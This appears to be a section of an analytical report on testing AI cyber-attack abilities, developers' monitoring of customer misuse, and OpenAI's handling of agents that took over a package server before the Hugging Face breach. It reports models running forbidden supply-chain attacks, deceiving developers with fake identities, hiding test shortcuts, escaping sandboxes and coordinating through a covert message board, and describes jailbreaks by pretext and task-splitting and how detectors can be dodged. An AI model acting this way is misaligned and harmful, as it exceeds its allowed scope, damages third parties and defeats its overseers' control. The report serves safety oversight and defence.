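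Testers need more runs to reliably detect differences of the size seen in the spring. They would need about 42 runs of each model for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent at the usual significance level. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost about $7,000. Paying people to read the records would cost more, but that seems a reasonable price when a release decision depends on the comparison. AISI also gets more information from ten runs by counting how many of the 32 steps each run completes, which distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 30 from one that fails at step 3.

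### Task length

Because a pass rate applies to only one set of tasks, AISI compares models over several years by estimating a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks was 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. If the horizon is *H* now and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months.

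In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI wrote in May that it couldn't yet tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

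The institute tested whether the February estimate depended on any one model and found that leaving out a single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated from METR's data that horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months. These results give the cyber estimate some support, but neither check addresses how the task lengths were measured. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks are too short to show where its reliability would begin to fall.

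AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, because without the limit the models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens. The limit makes the models comparable, but it also affects the trend, since newer models gain more from a higher limit. AISI later reported in a post on computing budgets that raising such limits changes how quickly the most capable models appear to improve. The doubling time is therefore good evidence that progress is fast, but much weaker evidence of the exact rate.

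### People working with a model

All these results come from models working alone, whereas misuse involves a person. *Uplift* is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model's help than without it. To measure it, a researcher would randomly divide people of similar skill into two groups, give both the same simulated target and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups in success or in time taken. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI tools may already be better hackers.

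A benchmark has no comparison group working without the model, so it can't show how much of the work a person would have managed anyway. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, although Help Net Security reported AISI's view that a person steering the agent might improve the results. AISI has also developed a way to measure how models assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

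Getting a large enough sample is much harder with people than with models. The calculation that gave 42 runs per model also gives 42 people per group, and a task like The Last Ones would take each person about 20 hours. Skilled participants are scarce, and results from students may not apply to professional criminals.

Autonomous tests partly measure how much a model helps unskilled attackers. If a model can complete an attack by itself, someone who couldn't have managed any of it gains at least that ability, provided they can get the model to cooperate. AISI noted that a real attacker would still have to gain a first foothold and either avoid the defenders or act before they can respond. The tests are a much poorer measure of how much a model helps an expert, who could have done much of the work unaided.

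### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Benchmarks and cyber ranges measure a model's ability, which is whether it succeeds when told to attack. Its tendency is whether it attacks when nobody has asked it to, or when its instructions forbid it. Ability matters most in misuse, because the customer already intends the attack. For a model to take an unauthorised action, it needs both the ability and the tendency.

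Ability tests also unintentionally measure some of a model's tendencies. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The researchers read the records and found that the newer model often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. In a few runs, an agent that had given up on its assigned flaw went looking for entirely new ones instead of stopping. Wang and colleagues rightly treated this as a sign of ability, but it is also a tendency, and a worrying one in an agent whose task has no solution, as OpenAI found in July.

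In September, AISI used a simulation to measure how often models attacked open-source software outside their assigned scope. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. Before its release, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

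Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Its requests for permission were therefore not a reliable safeguard.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a *honeypot* evaluation, which gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. Given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its assigned scope in 48.2 per cent of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI results cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In OpenAI's larger simulation of internal work, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which gives these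 counts, adds that Astra searched for credentials more often.

Both sets of results can be right. The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed, so a more skilled model can complete more attacks while attempting fewer. For example, a model that tried in 40 per cent of runs and succeeded in a sixth of those attempts would complete an attack in about 7 per cent of runs. A more skilled model that tried in 35 per cent and succeeded in five-sixths of its attempts would complete one in about 29 per cent. These attempt rates are invented, and skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI reported that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. The settings also differed, and a model may have learned to leave its test infrastructure alone but not other people's software.

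AISI has also measured how often models broke the rules of its ordinary cyber tests, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system that wasn't the target. The AI news site The Decoder reported rates from 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs, which puts its true rate between about 11 and 18 per cent. AISI found no clear link between rule-breaking and ability across developers, and thought training methods had a large influence. A lab therefore can't infer whether a model will follow the rules from how well it hacks, and has to test for both.

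### Testing with the safeguards off

ExploitGym shows that safety filters can hide a model's ability. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with OpenAI's safety filters off and none with the default filters on. In 88.2 per cent of cases, the default filters stopped the model before it used any tools.

Testers want to know what a model can do without its filters because filters can fail. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates ways around the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Anyone can also download models with open weights and run them without the developer's filters. AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects them to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. Defenders need to know about such abilities before open-weight models have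 them.

But removing the filters also makes the test more dangerous, and the danger grows with the model's ability to attack computer systems. Because the test is meant to measure that ability, testers have to set up the sandbox before they know how strong it must be.

In one AISI test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed, and nothing leaked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

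Testers also disagree about internet access. In a later exercise, AISI gave agents access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it, and some of the agents targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents which uses of the connection were allowed and which were forbidden. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had internet access and the classifiers were turned off.

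Willison's argument is stronger, at least for tests that don't need a live connection. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and two models still solved it every time. Testers can put ordinary tools in the sandbox beforehand. An offline test is less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up, but it would understate the model's ability, which is a much smaller problem than a break-in.

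### Why a score can mislead

The most common error is probably underestimating a model. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing power. If elicitation is weak, a capable model may score low and testers may mistake it for a weak one. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 stopped improving within half an hour, but Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks when researchers extended its limit from two hours to six. Each model also got only one attempt per task and no specialist tools. Together, the models solved 239 different tasks across all time limits, while the best model solved 157 in two hours.

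Wang and colleagues accept that more attempts and resources might raise the scores. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI likewise describes its Zero Energy findings as a floor. Such findings can show that a model has reached a safety threshold, but not that it remains below one. A later checkpoint may also be stronger than the one tested.

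Leaked answers inflate scores. A model may have seen a solution in its training data, or it may find one during the test. To address the first problem, OpenAI added flaws that had become public more recently when it tested Astra. The ExploitGym paper notes that complete exploits for its tasks aren't widely available, and its judge is supposed to reject copies of public ones. AISI checks for shortcuts taken during a test by reading the records by hand. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results include no undetected cheating.

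Undetected cheating is hard to rule out. AISI found that models, when asked, described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time, and that they often took a shortcut without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Its automated monitor may also miss cases. AISI acknowledges that rule-breaking significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading records by hand is still the best of these checks, but it gets harder as runs grow to tens of millions of tokens.

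A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere. This affects measurements of what a model tends to do more than measurements of what it can do, because suspecting that a network is fake doesn't enable a model to complete a difficult attack. But the model may behave well because it expects to be graded, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Recognition is difficult to prevent. In April, an agent that AISI had placed in a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite measures to stop it.

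AISI called the model's ability to recognise tests the main limitation of its September test of Astra. It replied that, given the records and earlier incidents, the model might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. That claim is modest, and the incidents on real systems make it hard to dismiss. OpenAI's result of zero on the honeypot needs at least as much caution. The company revised Astra's system card to explain how the honeypot related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face breach, and to say more about models recognising tests. A test modelled on a known incident can check whether that failure has gone away, but as AISI observed, a full assessment also has to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

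Simulated networks also lack human defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alerts. In an exercise like this, an attack that is easy to detect scores as well as a stealthy one. Haigh acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, and AISI had to turn off one Windows defence that didn't work well in the simulation.

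AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. Until results from the defended ranges appear, nobody can say how much a good security team would reduce the success rate. But many organisations don't have such a team, and real networks contain old, unpatched machines, which Zero Energy did not. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

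## How monitoring of customers finds misuse after release

Once a model is on sale, customers choose its tasks. Almost all of them use it for ordinary work, but a very small number want to break into other people's systems. Developers try to find those few with several layers of safeguards and a staff of investigators. Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the developers' own reports on the attackers they caught.

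### From a refusal to a ban

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with an attack. But companies pay *penetration testers* to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers send much the same requests as criminals. The model usually has no evidence of who is asking except what the customer tells it.

Classifiers check for misuse separately from the model, so a customer who gets the model to help still has to get past them. Anthropic also uses probes, which look for signs of dangerous work in a model's internal activity instead of its text. It expanded them after studying the behaviour of attackers it had banned. Google combines classifiers with protections inside its Gemini models and disables malicious accounts.

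Refusals and classifiers can both miss an attack that someone has split into small requests. One request might be to list the services on a network, another to check whether a password works, and a third to sort a database by customer. A system administrator might do all of this in an ordinary week, but it is much more suspicious if one account does it to thirty companies in a night. Developers therefore also review an account's whole history. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as focusing on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

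A developer can also ask customers to prove who they are, and it can reserve the most dangerous functions for people it has vetted, as OpenAI did for Astra. With an identity check, a reviewer can see who is behind a suspicious account, though the check doesn't detect an attack.

The last layer is a threat-intelligence team, which investigates suspected attackers. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about its own team, leads from automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources can all trigger human review. Investigators then read the account's activity, try to establish who is behind it, ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, about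 an account producing propaganda for radio in the Central African Republic.

These descriptions don't give the classifier score or the number of flags that would trigger a human review. There is a good reason to keep those thresholds secret, since an attacker who knew them could stay below them.

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. It found them through automated safeguards and investigations. From these accounts, the company concluded that dangerous attackers were now distinguished by their skill at *orchestration*, organising many AI agents and tools into one operation, rather than by technical skill.

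### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic gives each group of attackers it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The best known is GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group's operation against about 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

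The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told the model it was helping with defensive testing. Their software divided the attack into technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own, and passed them to several copies of the model. Claude explored the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

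People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploration to exploitation and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. From the pace and volume of requests and the pattern of activity, Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. These signs are reasonable evidence that nobody was typing each command, but weaker evidence of how much human skill the operation needed, because the operators had already built the software that directed the model.

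Claude also made the attackers' work harder, because they had to check all of its findings. It often exaggerated them and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The false story had got past the model's training to refuse, but the sustained attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the pattern of activity mattered more than any single request. Over ten days, the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

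Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers worked before anyone noticed. In November 2025 the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, but in its September 2026 report it described the campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large-scale extortion operation that the company had identified in June and that, like GTG-1002, used Claude Code. The criminal got into victims' internal networks through compromised VPNs, the connections that staff use to work remotely. People directed the operation throughout, whereas the operators of GTG-1002, three months after the June case, mostly approved work that the model had already done.

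### The intrusions of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers the five main intrusion cases. Several of them involve an *API key*, a credential that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use billed to the customer.

| Group | Targets | The model's work | People's work | Known timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
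| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone makers | Ran phishing (deceptive messages that steal access), entered networks, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Chose targets, adjusted the automated workflows | Several days spent analysing one stolen drone vision system |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | Software and technology companies, an airline, an energy company | Made sense of unfamiliar systems, extracted data | Set general goals, demanded payment | Hours for some breaches; about three weeks' use of one stolen API key |
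| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Searched for flaws around the clock, wrote and tested exploits | Developed the workflows, took part in intrusions | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | Explored and attacked several targets in parallel | Set the scope for each target | About four days for the 30 AI companies |
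| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | 42 organisations connected with European politics; access to at least 14 | Helped write an exploit, reviewed code, managed sub-agents | Chose targets and directed the agents | One month |

Anthropic says that in every case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. It says much less about how it first noticed each group. This makes its customer monitoring hard to judge, because a ban can result from a classifier catching an attack on the first day or from a victim complaining in the third week.

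Some of the bans came after major data thefts. GTG-20006 took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. GTG-50014's affiliates stole over a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work.

Anthropic warns against assuming that the most autonomous attacks are the worst, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. It also found that the attackers used stolen credentials, unpatched systems and other familiar weaknesses, and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The model let a few people exploit far more of these weaknesses at once.

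The company's claims about uplift, or how much AI added to an operation, are harder to assess. It judges uplift from the operation's speed, scale and depth, but a real attack, like a benchmark, has no comparison group. The activist behind GTG-50029 may well have been unable to reach 14 organisations without AI, but investigators can't know how many he or she would have reached.

These intrusions all involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may have worked, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had used those models undetected.

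### Attacks that one developer can't see

A developer can monitor only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) observed that attackers may use several AI models at different points in an operation. If an attacker finds a flaw with one developer's model and writes the exploit with another's, each developer sees only part of the attack.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some engaged in malicious cyber activity. However, the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mainly cover scams and covert influence operations. None involves network intrusion, so the report has no case from early 2026 to compare with the Anthropic cases.

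Google has a wider view because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. When attackers use Gemini, Google can act on their accounts. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes two cases from Google's February 2026 report. A Chinese group called Temp.HEX used Gemini to compile information on people in Pakistan, and another group, UNC6148, used it to look for email addresses and account details before a phishing campaign against Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled both groups' assets. It had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve a "paradigm shift" with AI.

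By May, Google had found criminals with a working zero-day exploit, which it was confident they had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on many victims, but mistakes in their implementation probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. A Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* adds that Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. If so, Google could not have found them by monitoring Gemini accounts.

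Google's strongest case came in November and depended on an attacker leaving a server exposed to the internet. The server held data stolen from victims and a program called exploit_agent, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The program compared web applications before and after a security patch to work out what the patch had fixed. It then wrote an exploit and ran it on sites that might not have installed the patch. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person involved. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

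The exploit_agent program was connected to several frontier models and to local ones, which run on the attacker's own computers. No developer can ban a user from a local model. Instead of customer monitoring, detecting misuse of local models has to rely on discoveries like Google's or reports from victims.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even on its own platform, a developer has to find a few attacks among a huge number of ordinary sessions. As an invented example, suppose it handles 10 million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest.

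The detector correctly flags 95 sessions, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the 9,999,900 innocent sessions, or about 10,000. Only 0.9 per cent of the roughly 10,095 flags are therefore correct. If the developer automatically banned every flagged customer, it could ban about 105 innocent people for each attacker. If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, they would need almost 1,700 hours.

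Adding a second detector that looks at something different can help a lot, even if it is much worse than the first. For example, it might check whether an account is contacting many unrelated companies' systems, and catch 80 per cent of malicious sessions while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of innocent ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's and a person reviews only the sessions that both flag, that person will see 76 of the 95 malicious sessions and 100 false alarms instead of 10,000.

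The calculation can also be done with odds. The odds that a random session is malicious are 1 to 99,999. Each signal multiplies the odds by the rate at which it flags malicious sessions divided by the rate at which it flags innocent ones, which is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for the first signal and 0.80/0.01 = 80 for the second:

(1/99,999) × 950 × 80 ≈ 0.76

So there are 76 real cases for every 100 false ones. The price is that the developer now misses 24 attacks instead of 5.

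| Rule for human review | Malicious sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 76 | 100 | 43% |
| Both signals, where the second also flags half of the first's false alarms | 76 | 5,000 | 1.5% |

As the last row shows, almost all of the benefit depends on the classifiers being independent. Two classifiers that both react to exploit code will both wrongly flag the same penetration tester. The second flag adds little information and makes the error look more certain.

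Linking sessions by account gets more evidence from the same detector. Suppose that the 100 malicious sessions come from five accounts, that every customer account has 20 sessions, and that a person reviews an account after three flags. Each attacker's account will collect about 19 flags. If false alarms occur at random, an innocent account has roughly a one in 900,000 chance of collecting three, so out of half a million innocent accounts, usually no more than one will be sent for review by mistake.

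In practice, false alarms aren't spread randomly across customers. If 1,000 security professionals each triggered ten of the 10,000 false alarms, the same rule would send all 1,000 to review along with the five attackers. An attacker could also spread the work across dozens of accounts so that none reached three flags.

### Knowing who the customer is

The 1,000 security professionals are a major reason to offer vetted access. If a developer knows that an account belongs to a penetration-testing company, it can interpret the flags differently and unlock functions that its classifiers block for everyone else. It can also contact the company about unusual activity on the account. Reviewers can then focus on unvetted accounts.

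Anthropic's cases show how hard it is to decide whom to trust. Two of GTG-10007's operators were computing students. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive hacking job. In the GTG-50014 case, an attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he or she had also broken into and extorted. The former intern and this attacker could both have shown a reviewer a real name and real security experience.

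Criminals can also defeat identity checks. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The group also set up imitation verification sites, where victims completed a real identity check and the group took over the verified session. The targets were other companies' services, but the same methods would plausibly work against an AI developer.

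Attackers also target vetted organisations, since breaking into one may be easier than getting approval. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. However, it tricked an AI vendor's automated test system into revealing the vendor's API keys for several developers' models, then used those keys in further attacks.

Stolen keys are probably the biggest weakness in monitoring by account, because they give attackers a paying customer's reputation as well as free computing power. The activist behind GTG-50029 ran the whole campaign on stolen keys and switched among them to blend in with the owners' own traffic. A long, harmless history counts in an account's favour during a review, but the history of these accounts came from their owners.

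A developer can look for stolen access by watching for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model, which works best when the thief uses it heavily. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which attackers entered companies' cloud systems to use the companies' AI services. Help Net Security reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases and up to $1 million in the worst. In another case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who turned on AI services in a victim's cloud account and requested larger quotas of graphics hardware. Google disrupted several such campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets. Revoking a stolen key also interrupts service for the customer who owns it, so a developer has reason to confirm the theft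 first.

Safeguards also hinder defenders. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with a Chinese open-weight model because it couldn't rely on an American one. An investigator has to show the model the intruder's commands and code and ask what they do, and a filter may be unable to distinguish this from preparation for an attack. The safeguards on American products did not stop the break-in, because OpenAI had run its agents without the production classifiers.

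Vetted access could solve this problem for companies that apply in time. A company that discovers an intruder can't wait for a developer to check its identity, so defenders should be able to get approval either before an emergency or very quickly during one. Otherwise, open-weight models will remain the safer choice for incident response, even when a closed model is better at the work.

### How much to trust the developers' reports

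Outside critics have complained that these reports contain few details anyone can check. The complaint was fair for Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, which named no victims and gave no *indicators of compromise* (technical traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records). Readers had to take the company's word for almost everything. Victims may have wanted to stay anonymous, though, and the attackers mostly used common open-source tools, which leave fewer distinctive traces.

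The September 2026 report was better because it included indicators for several groups, and other organisations had published related findings. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had, two months earlier, described how GTG-20006 attacked hotel guests through their Wi-Fi. It also noted that its own attribution agreed with public reporting that linked the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. An FBI warning on 13 November also supports part of the broader trend. The FBI said attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August.

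Critics also point to the companies' commercial interest, since a report about a frightening attack advertises the power of the model. Anthropic, which sells AI for defence, ended its account of GTG-1002 by encouraging security teams to use it, and Google sells security services. Anthropic answers that the abilities attackers exploit are also crucial to defenders, and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. It later added that it had a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services. Companies also have a commercial reason not to publish such reports, which can reveal that their product helped spies break into government agencies or made up some of its findings. The criticism is a good reason to distrust words like "unprecedented", but a weaker reason to doubt that the intrusions happened.

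The most important objection is that the reports cover only the attackers who got caught. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude, and that it picked its 2026 cases because they were notable and new. Nobody can estimate total misuse from such a selection. An increase in bans could mean more attacks or better detection. The detector's 95 per cent success rate in the worked example was known because the number of malicious sessions was invented, but a real developer doesn't know how many it has missed.

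Developers could roughly measure how well their monitoring works by hiring people to stage attacks from ordinary-looking accounts, then publishing how many were caught and how long it took. The results would probably be too favourable, since staged attacks tend to resemble known ones, but outsiders would still learn more from them than from a list of attacks the monitoring caught.

Anthropic's accounts of GTG-1002 and the 2026 intrusions don't mention any internal warning about a particular customer before that customer's attack. The closest is a general statement that the company had predicted these capabilities would keep developing. The omission is weak evidence that nobody raised a concern, because each company decides what to put in its reports.

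A developer could in principle recognise a customer's preparations for an attack and act before there is a victim. GTG-10007 tested exploits on its own copies of security products, and the activist behind GTG-50029 used Claude to build a practice environment for an exploit before using the exploit on real websites. However, legitimate security researchers do much the same things.

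## The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

The preparations for the Hugging Face breach took place on OpenAI's servers, and staff noticed parts of them at least three times before there was a victim. The fullest account of those weeks is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. In it, the company describes its own mistakes, and it rarely explains why anyone made a particular decision. The report gives times in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

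A warning can fail in three ways: nobody notices the sign, someone notices it but misjudges it, or someone understands it but the people who could act never hear about it. Better monitoring helps only with the first. At OpenAI it would have solved at most part of the problem, because people had already seen some of the most important signs.

### Late May: notes on the package server

The trouble began in ordinary training runs. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that required files it couldn't reach without internet access. It tried to reach the internet through the package server, which ran Artifactory. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using a login that OpenAI had issued to all of them. By 26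 May, agents had also found a way to make the server fetch pages from the internet for them, partly with help from the notes.

Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI hasn't said which team it was, what it concluded or whom it told. The company says only that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed. Outsiders can't tell whether the team understood what it saw and failed to pass it on, or thought the behaviour was just a curiosity.

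The team may have seen very little. Investigators later found that notes had been accumulating for two weeks, and that on 26 May agents had used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform and set up a relay there for reaching other sites. This happened in an unrelated research run, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected to the July breach. But agents were already writing to Hugging Face without permission more than six weeks before the break-in.

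The team could have asked for a pause in the affected runs, or asked someone to cut the server's outside connection and search it for more notes. It could also have told the security staff and let the runs continue. A pause would have delayed research over what looked like a minor oddity, an agent asking around for a missing file.

OpenAI continued training instead. On 11 June, it started training a new, highly persistent model that could reach the package server and read what earlier models had left there, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. This model was probably the research prototype that did most of the damage in July. OpenAI confirms that the prototype trained while the message board and the internet access were available. It also says that training reinforced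 the use of improvised channels, which likely made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model later. If so, the lack of a response in May both delayed the discovery of the problem and helped the July agents learn to cooperate.

### 27 June: a network scan

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

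Monitoring detected the behaviour that day, and the staff diagnosed most of it correctly but underestimated how much it mattered. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a plausible one is that scanning looks normal in a hacking test. However, ExploitGym asks an agent to exploit one particular program, and the task didn't include scanning OpenAI's network or exchanging messages with other agents.

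The staff probably also did not know that agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server at 20:15 the evening before the alert and had created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes. OpenAI gives no indication that the staff knew this. On 29 June the agents ran their own code on the server for the first time, which gave them lasting control of it.

Staff could have stopped the run, paused it while someone examined the server, cut off the server while the rest of the test continued, or let everything continue with a person watching. Pausing to examine the server would have been the best choice even given what they knew then, and would probably have revealed the new accounts. Stopping the run alone would have done less, because the accounts and the notes would still have been available to agents in other runs.

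A written rule might have produced a better decision. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which agent behaviour counts as an incident, such as scanning or unauthorised access, and isolating the agent before investigating. With such a rule, whoever was on call wouldn't have had to make that decision. Both 27 June and 4 July were Saturdays, though OpenAI hasn't said whether staffing played any part.

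The responders' diagnosis also did not reach leaders, who eight days later were dealing with a compromise of the same server without knowing about the message board their colleagues had identified. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's account of staff interpreting a warning correctly but the information not being passed on.

### 4–7 July: an outage and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it went offline. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings, which together showed that someone had gained administrator control of the server.

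The technical response was quick. Staff took the server offline that day, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. They removed the shared login from new research runs, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restricted the requests agents could make. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

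These steps all treat the episode as a server fault. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI says that rebuilding the server wiped the message board only as a side effect. It admits that it did not understand at the time what the board and the internet access implied for containing its models. The leaders had seen the compromise but misread it. They closed the way out, but the agents still had reasons to look for one, including tasks that no model had ever solved.

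Their ignorance of the message board is a weak excuse, because the company already had the information. A team had seen the board in late May, the 27 June responders had described it, and the saved storage presumably still contained the messages. But nobody could have known on 6 July that the server had other flaws that would let agents out again, which investigators learned later.

OpenAI chose to resume ExploitGym in full without an automated monitor reading the agents' reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI could have kept ExploitGym switched off until someone had read the saved storage, run the tests with packages already installed and no connection to the server, or restarted with a few hundred agents. It could also have resumed in full with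 the monitor, the option that would have taken the least time away from research.

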